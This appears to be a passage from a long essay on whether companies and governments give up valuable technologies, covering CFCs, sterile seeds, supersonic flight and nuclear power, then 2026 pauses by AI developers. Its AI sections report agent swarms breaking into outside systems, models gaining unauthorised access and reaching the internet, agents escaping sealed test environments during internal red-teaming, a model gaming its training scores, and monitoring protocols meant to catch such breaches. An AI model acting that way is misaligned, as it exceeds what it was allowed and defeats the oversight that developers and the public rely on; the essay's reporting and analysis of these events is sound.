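Companies have given up profitable products, but usually because a law required it, a substitute was ready or the profits were already falling. The scientists who called halts mostly stopped work that nobody yet sold. Joy expected companies to develop GNR for the market, so technologies that companies were selling, or hoped to sell soon, are a harder and more relevant test.

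### How common is restraint?

Matthijs Maas has the longest list of candidate cases. In an online comment, he said that it had about 160 and that he had rated each for how strong the restraint was and how well it would carry over to advanced AI, but he warned that many needed much more analysis. The examples he gave on Verfassungsblog go well beyond weapons. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines and spent the money on more practical computing.

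Danger does not seem to have been the reason in any of these three cases. Some of Maas's explanations are debatable. He attributed the decline of early American electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the short range of batteries probably mattered at least as much. AI developers clearly don't meet his condition that there be nothing profitable to sell along the way, since they sell each model while working on the next.

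The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
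| **Geoengineering to cool the planet** | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| **Nuclear power** | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| **Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers** | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives for COVID-19 |

These sums are huge, but most of the money would not have gone to the people who made the decisions. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cost only $1–10 billion a year, but no company could charge everyone who benefited from the cooling. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that Pfizer and Moderna might have gained little by finishing their vaccines two months sooner. It gives this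 uncertainty about who would gain as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also predicts that the value of AI will be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

Katja Grace was more confident. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she listed fracking, human cloning and much medical research among the valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. She guessed that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. As further evidence, she noted that Alexander Fleming saw mould affecting bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939. That delay came from neglect, so it suggests that a valuable technology does not always attract effort, but it is little evidence of whether people can hold back on purpose.

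The writer Kevin Kelly was much more pessimistic in *The Futility of Prohibition*. He looked for official bans on particular technologies by nations, religious groups or cultures over the past 1,000 years, and found about 40. He argued that the bans seldom lasted longer than the technology would have taken to become obsolete anyway, and that a technology banned in one place thrived elsewhere. He concluded that bans only postpone technologies, though he allowed that a delay might give people time to find a better replacement.

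### What the lists leave out

Kelly also argued that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up, but his chart includes only bans that have ended. On a chart drawn in 2006, for example, a ban that began in 1990 could appear only if it had lasted 16 years or less. Recent bans would therefore look short even if most were still in force.

Maas argued that forgetting causes an error in the opposite direction. When historians do come across a machine that nobody built, they may assume it could never have worked. A company has even less reason than a government to keep a public record of products it decided not to make, so restraint by companies is probably harder to count.

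Many abandoned technologies were bad investments, and counting them as restraint makes restraint look easier than it is. Companies also like to present commercial decisions as matters of conscience, so their stated reasons are weak evidence. The records can be poor even for famous cases. Kelly wrote that Japan outlawed guns for a century, while Maas said the ban lasted 250 years.

Nobody can therefore say what share of valuable technologies people have given up. It is more useful to ask how much money the decision cost, and whom, in a few well-documented cases.

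### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. They were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

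DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but meanwhile it campaigned against regulation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the company changed sides. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in aerosols, and others followed. The American government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market and had too many factories, and for more than a decade the price of CFCs did not rise faster than inflation.

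DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped funding the research. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case study, examines why the company did not act sooner. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in the late 1980s, gave part of the answer when he wrote that the substitutes could never compete on price. As long as CFCs were on sale, customers would buy them.

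A treaty could remove CFCs, the cheaper product, from the market. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would seriously deplete ozone, and its managers expected strict American regulation. In September 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits. A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998.

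Early in March 1988, Heckert said that DuPont still did not intend to stop production altogether. An international panel then found that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3 per cent over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe. Three weeks after Heckert's statement, DuPont announced a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

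DuPont may well have expected to make money from the ban on CFCs. It was selling about $600 million of them a year, roughly 2 per cent of its revenue. At a 10 per cent profit margin, which is probably generous for a business that Maxwell and Briscoe called marginally profitable, it was giving up $60 million a year. But it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. At five times the price, it could sell a fifth as much and keep the same revenue.

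A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had effectively chosen substitutes in 1986, when managers understood the commercial implications very well. They also say the ozone hole created the political pressure that made a treaty possible, so profit doesn't explain everything. Relying on substitutes was also risky. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that one promising substitute turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. Electronics companies switched to other cleaning methods instead of waiting for DuPont, and Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs.

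DuPont's support also depended on assurances that European producers would not gain an advantage. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries that did not join. Members stopped importing CFCs from these countries in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993, and later stopped importing their refrigerators and car air conditioners containing CFCs. Richer members also set up a fund for developing countries, with $240 million for the first three years and over $1 billion for the next six. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty. The OECD could not separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the money, but together they provided the penalty and the payment that firms in the earlier ten-firm example needed.

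Users paid much of the cost. American businesses and households had more than $128 billion of equipment that relied on CFCs, and a DuPont employee later estimated in *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout* that the change would cost tens of billions of dollars. Users accepted this partly because CFCs were a small part of a refrigerator's price and because they could replace their equipment gradually.

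### Sterile seeds

In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta & Pine Land, a cotton seed company, patented a way to engineer crops that produce sterile seeds. Farmers would have to buy new seed every year instead of saving it from their harvest. Campaigners named the technology Terminator and warned that it would hurt poor farmers. Monsanto, which had agreed to merge with Delta & Pine Land, took most of the blame.

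In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive promised the president of the Rockefeller Foundation that the company would not sell sterile seeds. Shapiro (1999) explained in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation* that Monsanto did not yet own the technology, which was at least five years from the market and might never work commercially, so the company was giving up little. He also left open the use of a different method, which would keep the seeds fertile but switch off the engineered trait that farmers had paid for.

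Monsanto therefore gave up no profit in 1999, and the expected future profit it gave up was probably modest. As an invented example, suppose a product has a one in four chance of earning $100 million a year for ten years, beginning in the sixth year. If investors discount future income by 10 per cent a year, that prospect is worth about $95 million today. Monsanto was worth well over $10 billion, so a 1 per cent fall in its share price would have cost its owners more. Graham (2001) wrote in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* that the controversy was hurting the share price and might have scared off potential buyers of the company. He gave most weight to the harsh rebuke that Monsanto had received from the head of the Rockefeller Foundation.

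Monsanto also had a substitute, because it could use patents and contracts to stop many farmers from saving its seeds. Its merger with Delta & Pine Land fell through that December, and it did not buy the company until 2007.

In May 2000 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field tests of sterile seeds until scientific data justified them, and set further conditions for commercial use. *Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (*Oryx*, 2000) called this a moratorium. Campaigners at the ETC Group (2000) had wanted a ban and thought the parties had failed. The decision was only a recommendation, and the United States has never joined the convention. No company is known to have sold sterile seeds since, but by 2003 a Monsanto employee had helped write a seed industry paper in favour of them, according to GMWatch's *Monsanto promotes terminator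 seed technology*.

Public opposition was probably the main reason for the pledge. But nobody was selling the product that Monsanto gave up, and the company went on to expand its business in other engineered crops. The case is much better evidence for what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment than for giving up a whole field.

### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the American government had military jets produce more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, and in April 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land.

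The ban ruled out the busy routes across the United States, but airlines were already losing interest. That January, Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and the oil crisis later that year made that fuel far more expensive. Britain and France spent more than £1 billion developing Concorde, and only 14 entered airline service. The makers would have had to sell more than 40 at about £23 million each to recover that sum, even if the aircraft had cost nothing to build.

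The ban therefore probably cost manufacturers little or no profit in the 1970s. Without it they would have sold more aircraft, but probably not enough to make a profit. Its later cost is harder to estimate. Because the rule limited speed instead of noise, even a quiet supersonic aircraft could not have flown at full speed over American territory. This must have discouraged investment in research that might have solved the noise problem.

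In January 2025, the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and set noise limits for supersonic aircraft instead. The ban had by then lasted 52 years, nearly twice as long as airlines flew Concorde. This counts against Kelly's claim that bans rarely outlast the technology, though he could fairly reply that the ban still only postponed it.

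### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is more valuable than the other three technologies, and some countries have paid heavily to avoid it. Italy voted against it in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl accident, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government, which wanted to build new plants, put the total cost of giving up nuclear power at more than €50 billion, or about €2 billion a year. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 per cent of voters rejected that government's plans.

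Germany got about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. After Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to close every plant, and the last shut in April 2023. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) cites a study of the effects of closing the first half of them. The study found that each year the closures added $1.6 billion to the cost of generating electricity, caused $1.8 billion of climate damage, and led to about 1,100 more deaths from air pollution. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion a year.

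Nuclear plants became too expensive to build in the United States, though the country never decided to give up nuclear power. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and AI Impacts mainly blames safety rules that became stricter, sometimes while a plant was under construction. To estimate the loss, AI Impacts started from an American cost of $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction makes up about 80 per cent, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter as much, which would reduce the construction cost to $30 and the total to $60.

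On this basis, AI Impacts assumed that nuclear power could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Replacing coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would then save $16 billion a year. But replacing natural gas would save almost nothing, and gas had overtaken coal as a source of electricity by 2022. The estimate also assumes that better rules alone would lower American costs to South Korean levels, although South Korea also benefits from having built many similar reactors in a row. The direct financial loss could therefore be between nearly zero and $16 billion a year, and much of the saving would probably have gone to customers through lower prices.

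The causes differ between countries. In Italy and Germany, public opposition worked through elections and referendums, and companies did not choose to stop. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. In the United States, high costs stopped construction, but opponents had helped bring about the rules that raised those costs. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also contributed. Because companies built few reactors, they had little chance to learn how to build them cheaply, which reinforced the restraint.

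Several countries have since moved back towards nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Switzerland's government proposed lifting a ban on new plants that August, and Italy's government drafted a law to allow nuclear power again. High gas prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and concern about climate change had made nuclear power more attractive. In the United States, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power for its data centres from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner plans to restart. But Germany has not reopened its plants, and Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, most of the Taiwanese who voted favoured restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

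### Which case comes closest?

| Case | Likely profit forgone | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Perhaps $60 million a year for DuPont, before any profit on substitutes | A substitute, and a law that created a market for it |
| **Sterile seeds** | None at the time | Public opposition |
| **Supersonic flight over land** | Little or none in the 1970s, unknown since | High costs, and a law prompted by noise |
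| **Nuclear power** | Up to billions of dollars a year, shared with customers | Public opposition in Europe, construction costs in the United States |

Nuclear power comes closest to what Joy had in mind. The technology worked, it was worth a great deal, and Germany and Italy gave it up mainly because people feared it. They could do so because they had other ways to make electricity. France and China kept building reactors, so the know-how was not lost, and a country that reversed its decision could buy a plant from abroad. The CFC phase-out came much closer to being worldwide, but it cost the main producer far less.

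None of the four technologies was a general-purpose field, one whose methods serve many industries and keep leading to new products. CFCs had many uses, but DuPont could stop making them and remain a chemical company. Monsanto continued to engineer crops, aircraft makers sold slower airliners, and German utilities sold electricity from other sources. A company built around genetics or AI would have no comparable business left if it gave up the field.

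Partial restraint also did more good in these cases than it might against the dangers Joy feared. A country that closes half its reactors removes roughly half its risk of an accident, whatever its neighbours do. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even restraint as strong as that on nuclear power would not be enough. The same is true of an engineered virus that spreads from one laboratory.

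## What have AI developers and governments been willing to stop?

AI developers stopped parts of their work several times in 2026, mostly for days or weeks and usually to fix something that had gone wrong. Google and Anthropic had earlier made open-ended promises to hold back, but both later withdrew them. Governments have banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour, which the European Union has prohibited since February 2025. But no major government has forbidden anyone to train more capable models, which is what Joy's proposal would require.

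### Two promises that did not last

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract under which the company's AI helped the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a note by the American privacy organisation EPIC, recounts that Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons, certain kinds of surveillance or technologies that undermine human rights. On 4 February 2025 the company dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that a spokesperson, when asked about the change, shared a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

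Google had given up some uses of AI but none of the research, and it went on building more powerful models. The Defense Department continued Project Maven with other contractors. Google's promise lasted more than six years, probably in part because it required little of the company. Google could also withdraw it easily, because no outsider could enforce it.

Anthropic's promise went further because it covered the development of AI itself. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system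 "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". As far as is publicly known, Anthropic never had to act on this commitment.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the commitment. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, which is the same objection Max More made to a partial halt. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to stop even if others did not.

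GovAI notes that policies like the 2023 one became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The two American laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so they kept more of the 2023 policy's documentation requirements than of its commitment to pause.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses followed incidents with agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by using software on their own. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during similar tests.

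The companies mainly paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement on the September pause.

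| Who and when | Trigger | What stopped | Length and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July** | The Hugging Face break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Some code execution returned fairly quickly; OpenAI reviewed the other work case by case |
| **OpenAI, summer** | The break-in, and later signs that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks, then resumed |
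| **OpenAI, summer** | The same concerns | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| **Anthropic, August** | Its own three incidents, and another that the UK's AI Security Institute reported | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training, most of which had resumed by 31 August |
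| **OpenAI, 20 September** | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, resumed on 1 October |
| **Anthropic, November** | No incident | The start of its next model's main training | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

OpenAI used the summer pauses to isolate its research computers more strictly and to extend its monitoring. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Because this extra computing continues after a pause ends, it may eventually cost the company more than stopping for two weeks did.

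OpenAI also simulated the original test to see whether Astra would repeat the July break-in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test and already knew which behaviour to look for. Less than three weeks after OpenAI published these figures, a research model got onto the internet.

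During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sealed test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI announced in October that it had repaired these weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found new vulnerabilities in a pilot review. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI decided for itself when its training was safe enough to resume, whereas international inspectors spent 21 months checking South Africa's account after it gave up its bombs.

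Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release protects customers and the public from a model but does not stop its developer from learning from it or training the next one.

Anthropic had also interrupted work before the summer incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its scores. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use as faulty. A company with no interest in restraint might have done the same, since a model that learns to cheat on tasks is also a worse product.

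In mid-August Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were strong enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of the month it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully paused, and that each had stopped the parts of its work it could not trust, until precautions were in place.

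### Six weeks without an accident

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of restraint, because it was not a response to a failure. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no security incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its behaviour, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

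Anthropic also began a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its staff may use the model for safety work but not for research on more capable successors. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November without waiting for Anthropic. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

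Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A broker also recommended the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. But it fits an argument by Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, that slowing down suits the developers. Each new model costs much more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier for them to become profitable. If he is right, the delay is weaker evidence that a company will make a sacrifice for safety, but companies may be more willing to agree to a slower pace.

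### Who wants a halt, and who wants a slower pace?

The strongest calls for a halt have come from outside the leading companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. That would make it a moratorium with no fixed end date. The statement was a few lines long and did not define which work would have to stop.

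Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, tried to define this in a draft treaty the following month. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union's special requirements begin. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another as large. Governments would track advanced chips and require owners to keep even fairly small clusters of them in monitored facilities.

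The draft treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Without that rule, better training methods would gradually undermine the limit on computing. Among recent proposals, the draft treaty comes closest to Joy's idea of limiting the pursuit of knowledge. Like Joy's idea, it would be hard to enforce, because mathematical research can be done without chips. The researchers acknowledged that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement.

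People who want a halt argue that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system far more capable than its makers does what they intend. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk very small.

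People inside the companies have mostly asked for the means to slow down. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later had 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They said competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The request would not itself forbid anything. Such concerns have become more common inside the industry since 2000, when Joy was unusual in raising them.

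In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to agree on limits to the pace, and the United States to seek coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that over nine hours one Saturday that month, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace.

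Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He had since changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in showed that a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. He believed that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

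On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law. Three would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would restrict development itself. A company that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Authorities could also block the training or use of models that passed certain capability levels without matching safeguards (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Amodei did not propose specific levels.

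If a company trained two such models a year, these waits would leave it unable to use its newest model for this work for four to six months of each year. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the work. But the restriction would still have a real effect, because AI now does much of the work at these companies. Claude, for example, writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems.

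A few hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be. Developers could raise the limit in steps, after showing they could reliably protect against the dangers of the next level. UA.News reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control. The company did not explain what governments should do or what should happen to a developer that broke the limit.

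American competition law is one reason such proposals need a government. Rivals that agree to slow down may be acting as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A statute would remove that legal risk and also bind companies that did not want to join.

### What governments have agreed to

No government has adopted any of these proposals for slowing or stopping development. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures requires a company to stop training a model. The same week, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

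A few days earlier, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States had announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and hold a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither country agreed to stop anything. Argentina and Brazil also began with visits and declarations that didn't require either to stop its nuclear work, and they signed their treaty on inspections six years later. The comparison gives some hope for the dialogue, although neither Argentina nor Brazil was close to making a weapon, and AI may change a great deal in six years.

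Policymakers had mixed reactions to Amodei's September essay, as White wrote in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, and one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it. The dispute was partly about whether federal rules should override state rules. Amodei has since argued that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

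### The case against stopping

Many opponents of a halt begin with what people would lose. Amodei, who opposes a halt but wants to slow down, thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Kurzweil made the same argument against Joy about cancer research.

The strength of the argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a year's delay in new treatments would lead to 20 million deaths (an invented figure). With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent could easily believe that a year of safety research would do that much, but someone who puts it near zero could not. The calculation also assumes that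 a halt at the frontier would delay all the treatments, whereas researchers could keep using existing models.

Doubt about the danger is therefore the most important objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They thought this would leave time to correct mistakes, and that governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting who can build powerful models. The incidents of 2026 can support either side. Amodei admitted that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and OpenAI needed only 11 days for its September repairs. But the agents pursued aims that their developer did not intend, and the developer needed several attempts to contain its models. Amodei's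 fear that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months is an untested prediction.

Companies and governments most often cite rivalry with China as a reason not to stop. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead. This is a good argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that binds both countries. The MIRI researchers proposed such an agreement, which would need monitoring that both governments trust. Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI computing power, so export controls on chips might protect the American lead during a short pause.

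Other critics worry about who would gain power from a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, called the regulator the "single point of failure" in Amodei's plan. He pointed out that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expected the leading companies to write the rules and shut out trailing competitors. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

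Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups, but he would let a regulator decide where the frontier begins. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI in public and mostly distrust the companies. Even without capture, a ban on training more capable models could help the companies that already have the best ones keep their lead.

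The critics have interests too. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, rejects the idea that the industry needs to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips to developers if it did. That does not make him wrong, any more than Albergotti's point about profits makes Amodei wrong.

### Renunciation, moratorium or product safety?

Most of the 2026 pauses were ordinary product safety measures, like an airline grounding aircraft that might have a cracked part until it can be replaced. After their agents escaped, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped the work they thought was unsafe, made repairs and resumed most of it within weeks. These pauses show that a developer will accept some delay and expense when it distrusts its own systems, but not whether it would stop work that it believed it could control and others considered too dangerous.

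Google's 2018 promise came closest to a renunciation, since it ruled out certain products with no end date. Nixon's decision on biological weapons was also unilateral, and a later president could in principle have reversed it. But the government destroyed its stocks within three years and joined a treaty that would have made a reversal much harder. Google destroyed nothing and signed no treaty, so it had little to undo when it changed its mind.

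Anthropic's delay of its next model comes closest to a moratorium, because it is temporary, open to review and not meant to fix a fault. But no other developer agreed to join it. A real moratorium would require at least two rivals to stop the same kind of training at the same time, with some way to check on each other. The heads of several companies have said they would welcome a slower pace, but by early December 2026 none had made such an agreement.
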